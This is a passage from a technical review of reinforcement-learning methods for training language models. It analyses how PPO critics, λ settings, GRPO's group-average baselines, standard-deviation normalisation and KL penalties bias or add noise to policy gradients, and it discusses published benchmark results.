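Critics also estimate values poorly for responses that the policy still produces but rarely repeats. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early reasoning steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes responses more diverse, PPO with a learned critic diverged, while PPO with values estimated from sampled continuations converged faster.

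### Targets that include the critic's own predictions

When λ is below 1, the critic's usual training target combines the final reward with the critic's earlier predictions. Using these predictions slows a tabular critic's learning but doesn't change what it eventually learns. Each complete refit carries information from the final reward back by an average of 1/(1−λ) tokens, which is 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. At that rate, an error at the start of a 1,000-token response takes about 50 complete refits to correct. At λ = 1, one refit is enough. A network may learn faster because it can generalise between positions, but each of its updates is only a small part of a complete refit.

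These targets can also make a poor critic look good. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. With λ = 0.99, the critic's explained variance quickly approached 1, but policy training remained unstable. The critic was predicting targets that contained its own predictions, as in the robot experiments eight years earlier. When they used the observed rewards as targets instead, explained variance was lower and more realistic, and training was more stable.

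Most recent recipes therefore use a separate λ for each model, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. In *VAPO*, removing this separation reduced the AIME score from 60 to 33. Of the four assumptions, the assumption that the critic's targets are correct is the easiest to satisfy, because it only requires setting the critic's λ to 1, but this does not remove bootstrapped errors from the policy's advantages.

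### Scores at different values of λ

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, setting the policy's λ to 1 gave the worst results, even though it removes bootstrapped errors altogether. It should have given the best results if those errors were the main problem. The table shows percentages for responses of up to 8,000 tokens, with the critic's λ fixed at 1 in the first four rows. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and Codeforces is a programming benchmark.

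| Setting | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| Policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Policy λ = 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |
| Without separate λ values | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |

The last two rows agree on three of their four scores. They could describe the same run, with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic and a misprint in one Codeforces score. In that case, the last row would not measure the harm from bootstrapped targets. Or someone may have copied scores from one row to the other, which would put the λ = 1 result in doubt.

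If the scores are right, the unbiased setting scored lower within the available training budget, but this doesn't show that it would eventually have reached a worse policy. With no KL penalty, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, and a policy that solves 29 per cent of the test problems is far from that. Noise more likely explains the lower score, because with λ = 1 every one of a response's several thousand tokens receives an advantage based on the same final outcome.

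The lower λ settings may have performed better without assigning accurate credit to individual tokens. At λ = 0.99, the final reward contributes almost nothing directly to the advantages of early tokens in a long response, so these advantages are close to zero if the critic's values barely change from token to token. This removes most of the noise and most of the signal for early tokens, and the policy learns mainly from the final part of each response. Those improvements could still carry over to earlier tokens because the policy uses the same weights at every position.

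The often-quoted rise in AIME accuracy from 5.6 to 49.0 also mixes two experiments. PPO scored 5.6 in the 8,000-token setting, where the repaired method scored 41.9 and GRPO scored 35.8. The 49.0 comes from runs with 16,000 tokens, for which the results table lists 48.8 for the repaired method and 38.9 for GRPO. At 8,000 tokens, most of the repaired method's gain over PPO brought it level with GRPO, which uses a simple group average instead of a critic, and the remaining lead was 6.1 points.

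By contrast, DeepSeek's published paper on its R1 reasoning model (2025) reports that on the MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it with λ = 1. Standard PPO uses the same λ to compute the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, so setting it to 1 also gives the critic unbiased targets. The result shows that the usual default of 0.95 was a poor choice, but not whether the advantages or the targets caused the problem.

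Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), an open-source project for training reasoning models, also kept the critic but used complete returns (λ = 1). *VAPO* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero's performance as comparable to that of critic-free methods. One would expect this if the critic served only as a baseline and was not much better than a group average.

Kazemnejad and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and also chose 1. Their critic had large errors, but with λ = 1 it affected training only as a baseline. VinePPO replaced the critic with the average outcome of nine sampled continuations at each reasoning step and computed advantages from the change between steps. Both methods give the correct policy gradient on average for fresh responses, so the difference in their results should mainly reflect noise in their gradient estimates. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 2.8 times fewer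 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The extra sampling made each training step slower, but VinePPO still took less time overall.

Li and colleagues' gain from a better critic also came at λ = 1. They point out that critic errors leave the expected gradient unchanged in this setting but can still alter the gradient on individual batches and determine which tokens PPO clips. A higher benchmark score after improving the critic is therefore weak evidence that the old critic had shifted the final policy. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Yuan and colleagues' method led GRPO and RLOO early, but its advantage shrank over time and ended up small, as it would if the critic mostly made learning faster.

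Qi and colleagues trained policies with different values of λ. After they had stabilised the critic, the policy with λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on new problems from AIME 2025 peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, training was slower and accuracy did not decline. Critic bias could have caused the decline, but so could ordinary overfitting, which is likely with such a small training set.

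### Recipes in 2026

Recent methods rely less on the critic correcting itself. They prepare it before the policy starts learning, train it on complete returns and give the observed reward more weight. The table compares three recipes from 2026 with the two from 2025. It lists the reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage estimate for a 5,000-token response.

| Recipe | Policy λ | Weight of the reward | Critic's learning rate relative to the policy's | Preparation of the critic |
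|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.95 or 0.99 | almost 0 | 2 times | about 100 steps |
| *VAPO* | adapts to length | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 times | 50 steps |
| Qi and colleagues | adapts to length | 0.08 | 10 times | 15 iterations |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 4 times | 20 batches |
| *T1* | 1 | 1 | 15 times | one pass through a dataset |

*VAPO* is the strongest evidence that bootstrapping doesn't have to ruin a policy. Its chosen constant makes early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic, yet it outscored a strong critic-free method by 10 points and reached 60 to 61 in three repeated runs. Its critic may have been better than those measured elsewhere, or the policy may have learned mostly from tokens near the end. *VAPO* reports no comparison between its critic's predictions and sampled values, so we can't tell which.

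Other groups also focus on fixing the critic's training. *EasyPPO* (2026) prepares the critic first, then trains only on fresh responses, and finds that the critic's predictions improve steadily while reward keeps rising. *S3AC* (2026) combines preparation, continued critic learning and prompt selection based on the critic's estimates, in experiments with models of up to 397 billion parameters. Critics have become practical at large scale, but published measurements still compare their predictions with sampled values or their policies with benchmark scores, not with a known π*.

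## Group averages as baselines

Group methods avoid the difficulties of training a critic, but GRPO's baseline is an average that includes the response's own reward, so unlike RLOO's, it changes the expected policy gradient. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but Zhou and colleagues note that variants such as Dr. GRPO and GPG skip this step. Without that division, we can calculate the effect of the group average exactly.

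### A response in its own baseline

A response's own reward makes up one G-th of the group average r̄. Separating it from the rest gives

r_i − r̄ = (1 − 1/G)·(r_i − average of the other G − 1 rewards)

Centring on the full group mean multiplies the RLOO advantage of every response in every group by 1 − 1/G. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO's advantages of 1 and −0.33 become 0.75 and −0.25. RLOO's leave-one-out estimate equals the true reward gradient on average, so centring on the full mean gives, on average, half of that gradient at G = 2 and seven-eighths at G = 8.

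If the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from each reward before centring, the reward and the penalty shrink by the same factor. All regularised returns are equal at π*, so the advantages there are still zero, and the shrinkage changes only the step size. Zhou and colleagues accordingly describe the two baselines as equivalent up to a rescaling of the learning rate by G/(G−1). Their main analysis has no KL penalty, so the shrinkage could not alter the balance between reward and penalty.

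With GRPO's usual separate penalty term, the factor weakens the reward but not the penalty, and training maximises

(1 − 1/G)·E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

This has the same optimum as the original objective with β·G/(G−1) in place of β. The table shows the effect in the earlier two-response example, where β is 0.5.

| Group size | Effective β | Probability of A at the endpoint | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
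| 2 | 1.000 | 0.405 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.528 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.571 | 0.590 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.533 | 0.620 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.508 | 0.642 | below 0.0001 |
| Any size, leave-one-out | 0.500 | 0.649 | 0 |

The endpoint stays within the tilted family, so lowering β or multiplying the advantages by G/(G−1) removes the error. Tuning β by experiment at a fixed group size already compensates for it, but the error can still make comparisons between group sizes misleading. Going from 2 responses to 16 with the same nominal β cuts the effective β by almost half, so the policy moves further from π_ref and earns more reward even if the larger group has no other benefit.

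### How close the average comes to the true value

The rest of the error in a group average is noise. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with an oracle that knows the true value also shows how large this noise is. For a single prompt, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient estimate is

σ²/G + O(1/G²)

where σ² is the noise that the oracle would have with one response. The first term is the oracle's own error, and the second comes from having to estimate the average. If the gradients of different responses are roughly uncorrelated and their sizes are unrelated to the reward, a short calculation shows that the second term adds about 1/(G−1) of the first. That is 14 per cent at G = 8 and 1.6 per cent at G = 64, the group size in the official DeepSeekMath implementation.

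They measured these errors on 500 arithmetic questions, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three configurations of increasing ability. The group estimator was close to the oracle with eight responses per question and nearly indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64. The estimator with no baseline had the largest error in every case.

Larger groups also have a cost, because a fixed sampling budget then covers fewer prompts. With B prompts and G responses for each, the error takes the form

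c₁/B + c₂/(B·G) + c₃/(B·G²)

Here c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts, c₂ is the oracle's noise and c₃ reflects the error in the group average. For a fixed total B·G, the best group size is √(c₃/c₁), regardless of the budget or the number of training steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, groups of 32 responses had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On the harder MATH problems, with one run per setting, groups of 64 did best at the two smaller budgets and groups of 128 at the largest.

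Zhou and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the maximum. With a constant learning rate, part of the bound never disappears. For small learning rates, this part is proportional to the learning rate times the gradient noise and reflects the usual fluctuation around an endpoint. The proof doesn't rule out a bad endpoint, though, because it assumes that the gradient is small only when the reward is close to its maximum. A policy that has almost stopped producing the best response violates this assumption, since its gradient is close to zero while its reward is still far below the maximum.

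### Hard prompts, easy prompts and mixed groups

The title of *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the claim that only noise remains. Yang and colleagues study rewards of 0 or 1 on a prompt that the model solves with probability p, so the true advantage is 1 − p for a correct response and −p for a wrong one. If all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, every centred advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. The paper therefore analyses only mixed groups, which contain at least one success and one failure.

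Let p be the policy's probability of success on a prompt. Within mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, the estimated advantages are provably too low on average when p is below one half, too high when it is above, and correct on average at exactly one half. This happens because leaving out uniform groups shifts the average baseline. On a hard prompt, most of the groups left out are complete failures, which have the lowest baseline, so leaving them out raises the average baseline and lowers the estimated advantages.

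If the probability of a correct response is p = 0.1 and the group size is G = 8, all eight responses fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so 57 per cent of groups are mixed, with both correct and wrong responses. The average baseline in mixed groups is 0.1/0.57 ≈ 0.176 instead of 0.1. A correct response in these groups receives an estimated advantage of 0.79 on average, although its true advantage is 0.9. The baseline is too high in every mixed group, because even a single success among eight makes it 0.125. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, a wrong response likewise receives −0.79 on average instead of −0.9. Yang and colleagues argue that training therefore learns too little from hard questions and over-exploits easy ones.

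The paper also contains the main reply to this argument, which is that its theorem concerns only the conditional distribution. Over all groups, the expected baseline equals p and the average error is zero. Uniform groups contribute zero to the expected update, so excluding them from the analysis cannot change it. The next table gives average advantages for the same example.

| Response | True advantage | Group mean, mixed groups only | Group mean, all groups | Leave-one-out, all groups |
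|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 | −0.100 |

The figure of 0.79 for a correct response is seven-eighths of the true value because the group average includes the response's own reward. Restricting the calculation to mixed groups barely changes this figure, since a correct response to such a hard prompt practically always has a failure in its group. The restriction does affect the figure for wrong responses. About 48 per cent of them belong to groups with no correct response and receive an advantage of zero. Including them brings the average from −0.168 to −0.088, which is again seven-eighths of the true value.

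With rewards of 0 and 1, this kind of error can't turn the gradient for a prompt in a different direction. Let a₁ and a₀ be the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. The average of ∇log π over all responses is zero, so correct and wrong responses contribute opposite amounts, and the expected update is

(a₁ − a₀)·∇p

The difference a₁ − a₀ is 1 for true advantages and 1 − 1/G for centred advantages. Any rule that computes advantages from the rewards in the group changes only this multiplier, as long as the responses come from the current policy.

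### When an algorithm replaces uniform groups

The multiplier can differ between prompts if an algorithm discards uniform groups and generates others to fill the batch. For the prompt with p = 0.1, the expected update from a mixed group is 0.875/0.57, or about 1.54 times the true gradient. The update is too large because mixed groups contain more successes than usual, even though the advantage of each correct response is too small. When uniform groups stay in the batch, their updates of zero bring the average back to 0.875 times the true gradient.

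If the algorithm replaces each uniform group with a group for a newly drawn prompt, the hard prompt enters the batch on only 57 per cent of attempts, which exactly offsets its larger updates. All prompts keep their relative weights, and the overall step becomes larger.

Retrying the same prompt until it produces a mixed group brings every prompt into the batch and weights each one in inverse proportion to its probability of producing a mixed group. Compared with a prompt that the model solves half the time, the weight is 1.7 times as large at p = 0.1 and 12.8 times as large at p = 0.01. For very hard prompts, the weight is roughly proportional to 1/p, as if training maximised log p instead of p. Very easy prompts gain weight in the same way. With a tabular policy and no KL penalty, this changes only how quickly the policy learns each prompt. But a network that has to trade prompts off against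 one another can converge to a different policy.

Either kind of replacement also upsets the balance with a separate KL term if the discarded groups take their penalties with them. When the penalty gradient is exact for the prompts that remain, the effective β for a prompt is

β·G/(G−1)·(probability of a mixed group)

At G = 8 this is 1.13β for p = 0.5, 0.65β for p = 0.1 and 0.09β for p = 0.01, so the penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. No single adjustment of β corrects this for every prompt, and the success probabilities change as the policy learns. Applying the penalty to every group, including uniform ones, avoids the problem. Subtracting the penalty from the reward also avoids it. All returns are then equal at π*, so every group contributes zero there, whichever groups the algorithm keeps.

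### A correction for hard prompts

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It tracks the model's recent success rate C across batches and compares each group's success rate p̂ with it. On harder prompts, where p̂ < C, it multiplies the advantages of correct responses by λ·exp(|p̂ − C|) and those of wrong responses by λ·exp(−|p̂ − C|), where λ is a constant unrelated to the λ in GAE. On easier prompts, it swaps the two factors. With C = 0.5 and λ = 1.3, if one of eight responses is correct, its advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.65, while the advantage of each wrong response changes from −0.125 to −0.11.

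By the formula above, when responses are fresh, this correction can change only each prompt's weight. With C = 0.5 and G = 8, it raises the weight of a prompt with p = 0.1 by about 28 per cent relative to one with p = 0.5. A prompt with p = 0.9 gains as much, because the stronger penalty on failures outweighs the weaker credit for successes.

Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO and two related algorithms, GSPO and DAPO, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations. For GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, and the gain was statistically significant on every benchmark over five independent runs. With the number of generated tokens held equal, the gain was 1.5 points. On the MATH problems, most of the gain came from the two hardest levels.

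None of these runs used a KL penalty or discarded uniform groups. The conditional error therefore could not have changed the direction of any prompt's expected gradient on fresh responses, and several of the paper's other results suggest that removing it was not the main source of the gains:

- Doubling the group size to 16 reduces the baseline error at p = 0.1 from 0.076 to 0.023, but it raised the average score only from 46.5 to 47.0.
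- With λ = 1, the score was 47.4. More than half of the improvement thus depended on multiplying every advantage by 1.3, which can't correct an error that differs between prompts.
- Yang and colleagues selected 50 prompts from each of two datasets on which exactly one of eight responses was correct, then generated 128 responses to each. The success rate was below one in eight for 24 prompts in one dataset and 15 in the other. For the remaining 26 and 35, the original baseline had not been too high.

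The theorem fixes p and averages over the groups that the prompt might produce, but in practice an algorithm has only one group, and p is unknown. A prompt with one success in eight may be harder or easier than that rate suggests, depending on the mix of prompts in the dataset.

A more likely explanation is that extra weight on rare successes is useful in itself, at least within a limited training budget. The published settings also split each batch of 256 prompts into mini-batches of 16, so later updates probably used responses from a slightly older policy. Strengthening positive advantages and weakening negative ones on these responses adds some imitation of that older policy, which could have affected the results.

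### Overestimated advantages

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, make two objections to the group average. The first is that the average of a small group falls below the true value about half the time. When it does, every advantage in the group is too high, and they argue that the resulting updates are too aggressive. They tested how often GRPO overestimates advantages on 80 tasks, treating the average of 128 responses as the true value and repeatedly drawing groups of eight. It did so in nearly half the groups.

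An unbiased baseline should produce about that many overestimates, balanced by underestimates in the other groups. Garg and colleagues accept that the errors average to zero over all groups but consider overestimates more harmful, because they favour responses that the policy already produces. When the responses are fresh and the loss is unclipped, the expected update does not have this asymmetry. The errors add noise and scale the expected update by 1 − 1/G.

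Their second objection is that, with graded rewards, a failed response can receive a positive advantage because the others in its group were worse on average. In one of their examples, a response with a reward of −1 belongs to a group that averages −1.125, so its advantage is +0.125. In an early batch of GRPO training, 18 per cent of all responses were failures with positive advantages.

If the policy's true value is −1.125, an exact critic would give the failed response, which scores −1, the same positive advantage, so this is not an estimation error. Making the response more likely raises the expected reward because it displaces responses that score −2. Once the policy's average rises above −1, the response's advantage becomes negative. The graded reward does not encode a requirement that failures never gain probability.

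CoRPO raises the baseline to a minimum threshold, the lowest reward that counts as correct:

b = max(threshold, r̄)

Every failure then has a negative advantage, but most of this change disappears from the expected update. Raising a response's reward by one unit raises this baseline by between 0 and 1/G, so the reward difference between two responses keeps between 1 − 1/G and all of its true size. With eight responses, the threshold strengthens the reward's contribution by at most one-seventh compared with GRPO, and it never reverses the order of two responses. The rest of the increase in the baseline lowers every sampled response's advantage equally, which averages out.

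Garg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge which of two answers was correct, in separate runs for programming and mathematics. The scores below are accuracies averaged over 16 samples.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
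| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0 | 47.2 |

GRPO did better than CoRPO on the task it trained on, and its training accuracy was higher throughout. We would expect the opposite if overestimated advantages had led GRPO to a worse endpoint for its own reward. CoRPO did better only on the other task, and in one of the two cases the difference was tiny. CoRPO therefore seems more likely to have limited overfitting than to have removed a bias.

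The restraint could come from effects that the expected update for fresh responses leaves out. Early in CoRPO training, positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, while in GRPO the two contributed about equally. Clipping also treats positive and negative advantages differently. A raised baseline is safest with recent responses, because with outdated ones it risks the collapse that Arnal and colleagues observed.

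### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

All of these results assume that a response's reward depends only on the prompt and the response. Some newer rewards also depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for being different from them, which developers use to stop a model from giving the same answer every time. For these rewards, subtracting the group average does change where training ends up, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

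Two quantities describe each possible response y. Its own value, own(y), is its expected reward. Its externality, ext(y), is the expected total reward of the other responses in the group when y is among them. With ordinary rewards, the externality is the same for every y and has no effect on training.

There are two natural objectives. If the aim is to maximise the group's average reward, the gradient should credit each response with own(y) + ext(y). If each response should maximise its own reward against a fixed set of others, the credit should be own(y) alone, which is what a policy gradient without a baseline provides. GRPO and RLOO instead follow

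own(y) − ext(y)/(G−1)

The minus sign comes from the baseline. When a response raises the rewards of the others, it also raises the average that the algorithm subtracts from that response's reward. Gao and colleagues compare the result to a zero-sum tournament, in which a response gains by lowering its competitors' scores.

In a group of two responses, subtracting the average reward cancels a diversity bonus, because both responses receive the same bonus when their answers differ. With G responses, a symmetric bonus that compares pairs keeps (G−2)/(2(G−1)) of the weight it has in the gradient of the group's average reward. This fraction is one-third for four responses and three-sevenths for eight, and it never exceeds half.

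The endpoint can be calculated when the aim is to reproduce a target distribution t over a fixed list of answers. The reward for an answer is 2t(y) minus the share of the other responses that gave the same answer. Suppose the target is a 60–40 split between two answers and there is no KL penalty. The formulas in the paper give these endpoints:

| Method | Probability of the more common answer |
|---|---|
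| True gradient of the group's average reward | 0.60 |
| No baseline | 0.70 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 0.73 |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 0.80 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 1.00 |

As the group grows, GRPO's result approaches 0.70, the same as without a baseline, and never reaches 0.60. Using a larger group or training for longer cannot remove the error.

Gao and colleagues tested such predictions on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that answered with a single letter, so that they could read its probabilities directly. In each of the 12 runs with a calculated endpoint, the absolute differences between the predicted and trained probabilities added up to at most 0.018. They then trained the model to reproduce the spread of answers to international opinion surveys. On questions held out of training, the model's squared error was 0.20 before this training. GRPO with two responses per question raised the error to 0.49 by concentrating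 probability on the majority answer, while training without a baseline reduced it to 0.13.

The Team-GRPO correction credits each response with G times the change it makes to the group's average reward. This gives an unbiased gradient for any reward that treats the other responses symmetrically, and pairwise bonuses need no extra model calls. Team-GRPO reduced the survey error to 0.08. With eight responses, its error was also 0.08, while GRPO's was still 0.18.

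A second experiment used open-ended requests and a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. Ten samples from the untrained model contained 4.3 distinct answers on average. After training with two responses per prompt, the average was 2.7 for GRPO and 4.6 for Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples. Putting more weight on diversity made the GRPO model's responses less diverse. With only two responses, the distance between them is the same for both, so multiplying by it only magnifies the difference in their quality.

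Increasing the weight can work for a simpler bonus that is symmetric and separate from quality. For a group of G responses, multiplying that bonus by 2(G−1)/(G−2) restores the correct expected gradient. The multiplier is 3 for four responses and infinite for two. For a product of quality and distance, Gao and colleagues prove that in general no single weight works at any group size.

These experiments had no KL penalty. With one, own(y) + ext(y) would replace the reward in the formula for the tilted optimum. Both quantities depend on the current policy, so the formula would become an equation that the optimal policy must satisfy. For GRPO with a separate penalty, the equation would have (1 − 1/G)·own(y) − ext(y)/G in place of own(y) + ext(y). The two credits generally rank responses differently, so retuning β cannot make up for the difference.

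## Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation

Centring on the group average multiplies the reward's expected contribution by the same constant, 1 − 1/G, on every prompt, and retuning β can offset that. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This divisor differs between prompts and changes as the policy learns, so no single change to β can offset it. When the KL penalty is a separate term, the division rescales the reward but not the penalty, which changes the policy that training converges to.

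### A penalty weight that depends on the policy

In a very large group, the average and standard deviation of the rewards match the policy's true average r̄ and standard deviation σ_π. The expected advantage of response y is then (r(y) − r̄)/σ_π. Balancing this against the exact gradient of the KL penalty gives the condition for an endpoint:

log(π/π_ref) = r/(β·σ_π) + constant

This is the formula for the tilted optimum with β·σ_π in place of β. But σ_π depends on π, so the formula defines the policy only implicitly.

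For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success probability p, σ_π is √(p(1−p)). The effective β is half the nominal one at p = 0.5, three-tenths of it at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and a tenth of it at p = 0.99. The penalty on a prompt therefore weakens as the policy becomes more reliable there, which lets it become more reliable still. In the earlier two-response example, where β is 0.5 and π_ref gives A probability 0.2, no policy that still produces both responses satisfies the condition, and the probability of A rises towards 1. The same happens at any β below about 0.9, and RLHF runs typically use much smaller values. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation above 1, the division initially raises the effective β instead.

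*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses the large-group case for rewards of 0 and 1. In each round, the policy moves to the exact optimum for advantages computed from the previous round's policy. The success probability then follows a recursion whose fixed points satisfy the condition above. Every fixed point lies above the reference policy's success probability, but there can be several. With β = 2 and a reference probability of 0.2, one fixed point is stable, at 0.409, and another is unstable, at about 0.994. Above the unstable point, the success probability climbs to 1. The tilted optimum has a success probability of 0.292.

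Mroueh presents the increase over the reference policy as a guarantee that GRPO amplifies success. The guarantee is weak because the tilted optimum for any positive β also has a higher success rate than the reference policy. In a test on GSM8K with β = 0.1, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its average success rate from 21 to 37.5 per cent. For this β, the theory predicts a final success rate of almost 100 per cent on any question that the reference model sometimes solves. The measured rates moved towards the predicted fixed points but levelled off before reaching them. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors.

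### Losing the size of the reward

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1, so a reward gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 10. If the penalty's gradient is exact and there are only two possible responses, training ends at the tilted optimum for a reward gap of 1, whatever the size of the actual gap.

Suppose that A's reward exceeds B's by only 0.1, with β = 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.2 for A. The tilted optimum gives A probability 0.234, because such a small gain justifies moving only slightly from π_ref. GRPO with groups of two gives A probability 0.649, which would be correct if the gap were 1. The result also depends on how the code computes the standard deviation. If it divides by G − 1 instead of G, the advantages are ±0.71 and A ends at 0.507.

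Larger groups make the error worse. Let p be the policy's probability of A, and let p̂ be A's share of a sampled group. Averaged over groups, A's advantage exceeds B's by

E[√(p̂(1−p̂))] / (p(1−p))

This expression does not contain the true gap. It equals 1 for a group of two, and it approaches √(G−1) when the policy almost always gives the same response. For a group of eight, that limit is 2.65.

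With more than two possible rewards, a small group can take the policy outside the tilted family. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. The tilted optimum gives them probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001. With groups of two and an exact penalty, training instead ends at 0.9999 for A and about 0.00005 each for B and C. Once A dominates, B and C are almost always paired with A, so both lose the comparison and receive −1 despite the large difference between their rewards.

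Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, point out that reward-model scores have no fixed range, which makes group advantages unstable. They treat dividing by the standard deviation as optional and, for open-ended tasks, deliberately discard the size of the reward by replacing the scores with ranks spaced evenly between 0 and 1. This stabilises the scale, but training a KL-regularised policy on ranks can't target the tilted optimum of the original reward, which depends on how much better one response is than another.

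### GRPO's own KL penalty

GRPO usually introduces a second error through its penalty, which has nothing to do with advantages. For each sampled response, it computes

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Averaged over responses from the current policy, this equals KL(π‖π_ref), as intended. Its gradient does not average to the gradient of that divergence, however, because the usual implementation differentiates the expression while treating the sampled responses as fixed. The result is the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Setting the expected update to zero then gives

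π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − Â(y)/β)

where Â(y) is the average advantage of y at the endpoint. The exponential in the tilted optimum has disappeared.

The table separates the two errors in the example with a true gap of 0.1, where the correct probability of A is 0.234.

| Advantage estimate | Exact penalty gradient | GRPO's usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No division, leave-one-out average | 0.234 | 0.236 |
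| Division, G = 2 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Division, G = 4 | 0.879 | 0.775 |
| Division, G = 8 | 0.977 | 0.824 |
| Division, very large group | 1 | 0.871 |

Here the division causes nearly all of the damage, and with larger groups GRPO's penalty limits it. The reverse divergence heavily penalizes dropping a response that π_ref often gives, so B keeps some probability.

The penalty does far more harm when the better response is rare under π_ref. The exact penalty on a response grows with log(π/π_ref), without bound, whereas the corresponding factor in GRPO's gradient, 1 − π_ref/π, never exceeds 1. If π_ref gives A a probability of 0.0001, then with groups of two and β = 0.5, the exact penalty holds A at 0.0007, while GRPO's penalty lets it reach 0.5. For very large groups, the limit on A's probability under GRPO's penalty is 1/(1+β²), or 0.8, for any nonzero reference probability, however small.

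Multiplying the penalty by the ratio of the current probability to the probability at sampling corrects the penalty's expected gradient. The ratio equals 1 when the policy hasn't changed since sampling, but it still has a gradient, which supplies the missing term. This correction does not change the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising solves both problems when each response has a fixed reward. All regularised returns are equal at π*, so the differences from the group average are zero, and a small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. Away from π*, the response with the highest return never receives a negative advantage and sometimes receives a positive one. For a tabular policy that gives every response some probability, π* is therefore the only endpoint. Near π*, however, the division magnifies tiny differences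 in return into advantages of about 1 in size, so the updates don't shrink as the policy gets close, and the policy keeps fluctuating unless the step size falls.

### A task where the right answer is a probability

Most experiments can't show whether an estimator biased the final policy, because nobody knows what the ideal policy is. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) uses a task where the ideal policy is known. The model predicts the probability that a random yes-or-no outcome will be yes, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so an ideal model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time.

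Bereket and Leskovec's first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of yes answers. The model was a table of adjustable numbers used to select one of 99 predictions, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The answers came from a large experiment that suppressed about 2,000 genes using the gene-editing technique CRISPR. They tested the model on genes whose suppression was not covered in its training.

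They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division, RLOO, and PPO. PPO used complete returns, so its critic served only as a baseline. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen no case.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Ranking score, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Ranking score, genes |
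|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the artificial task, GRPO learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these predictions give a calibration error of 0.24, almost exactly the measured value. GRPO's error stayed at 0.239 when training took ten gradient steps per batch instead of one, with either loose or very tight clipping, and no other method's error rose above 0.008.

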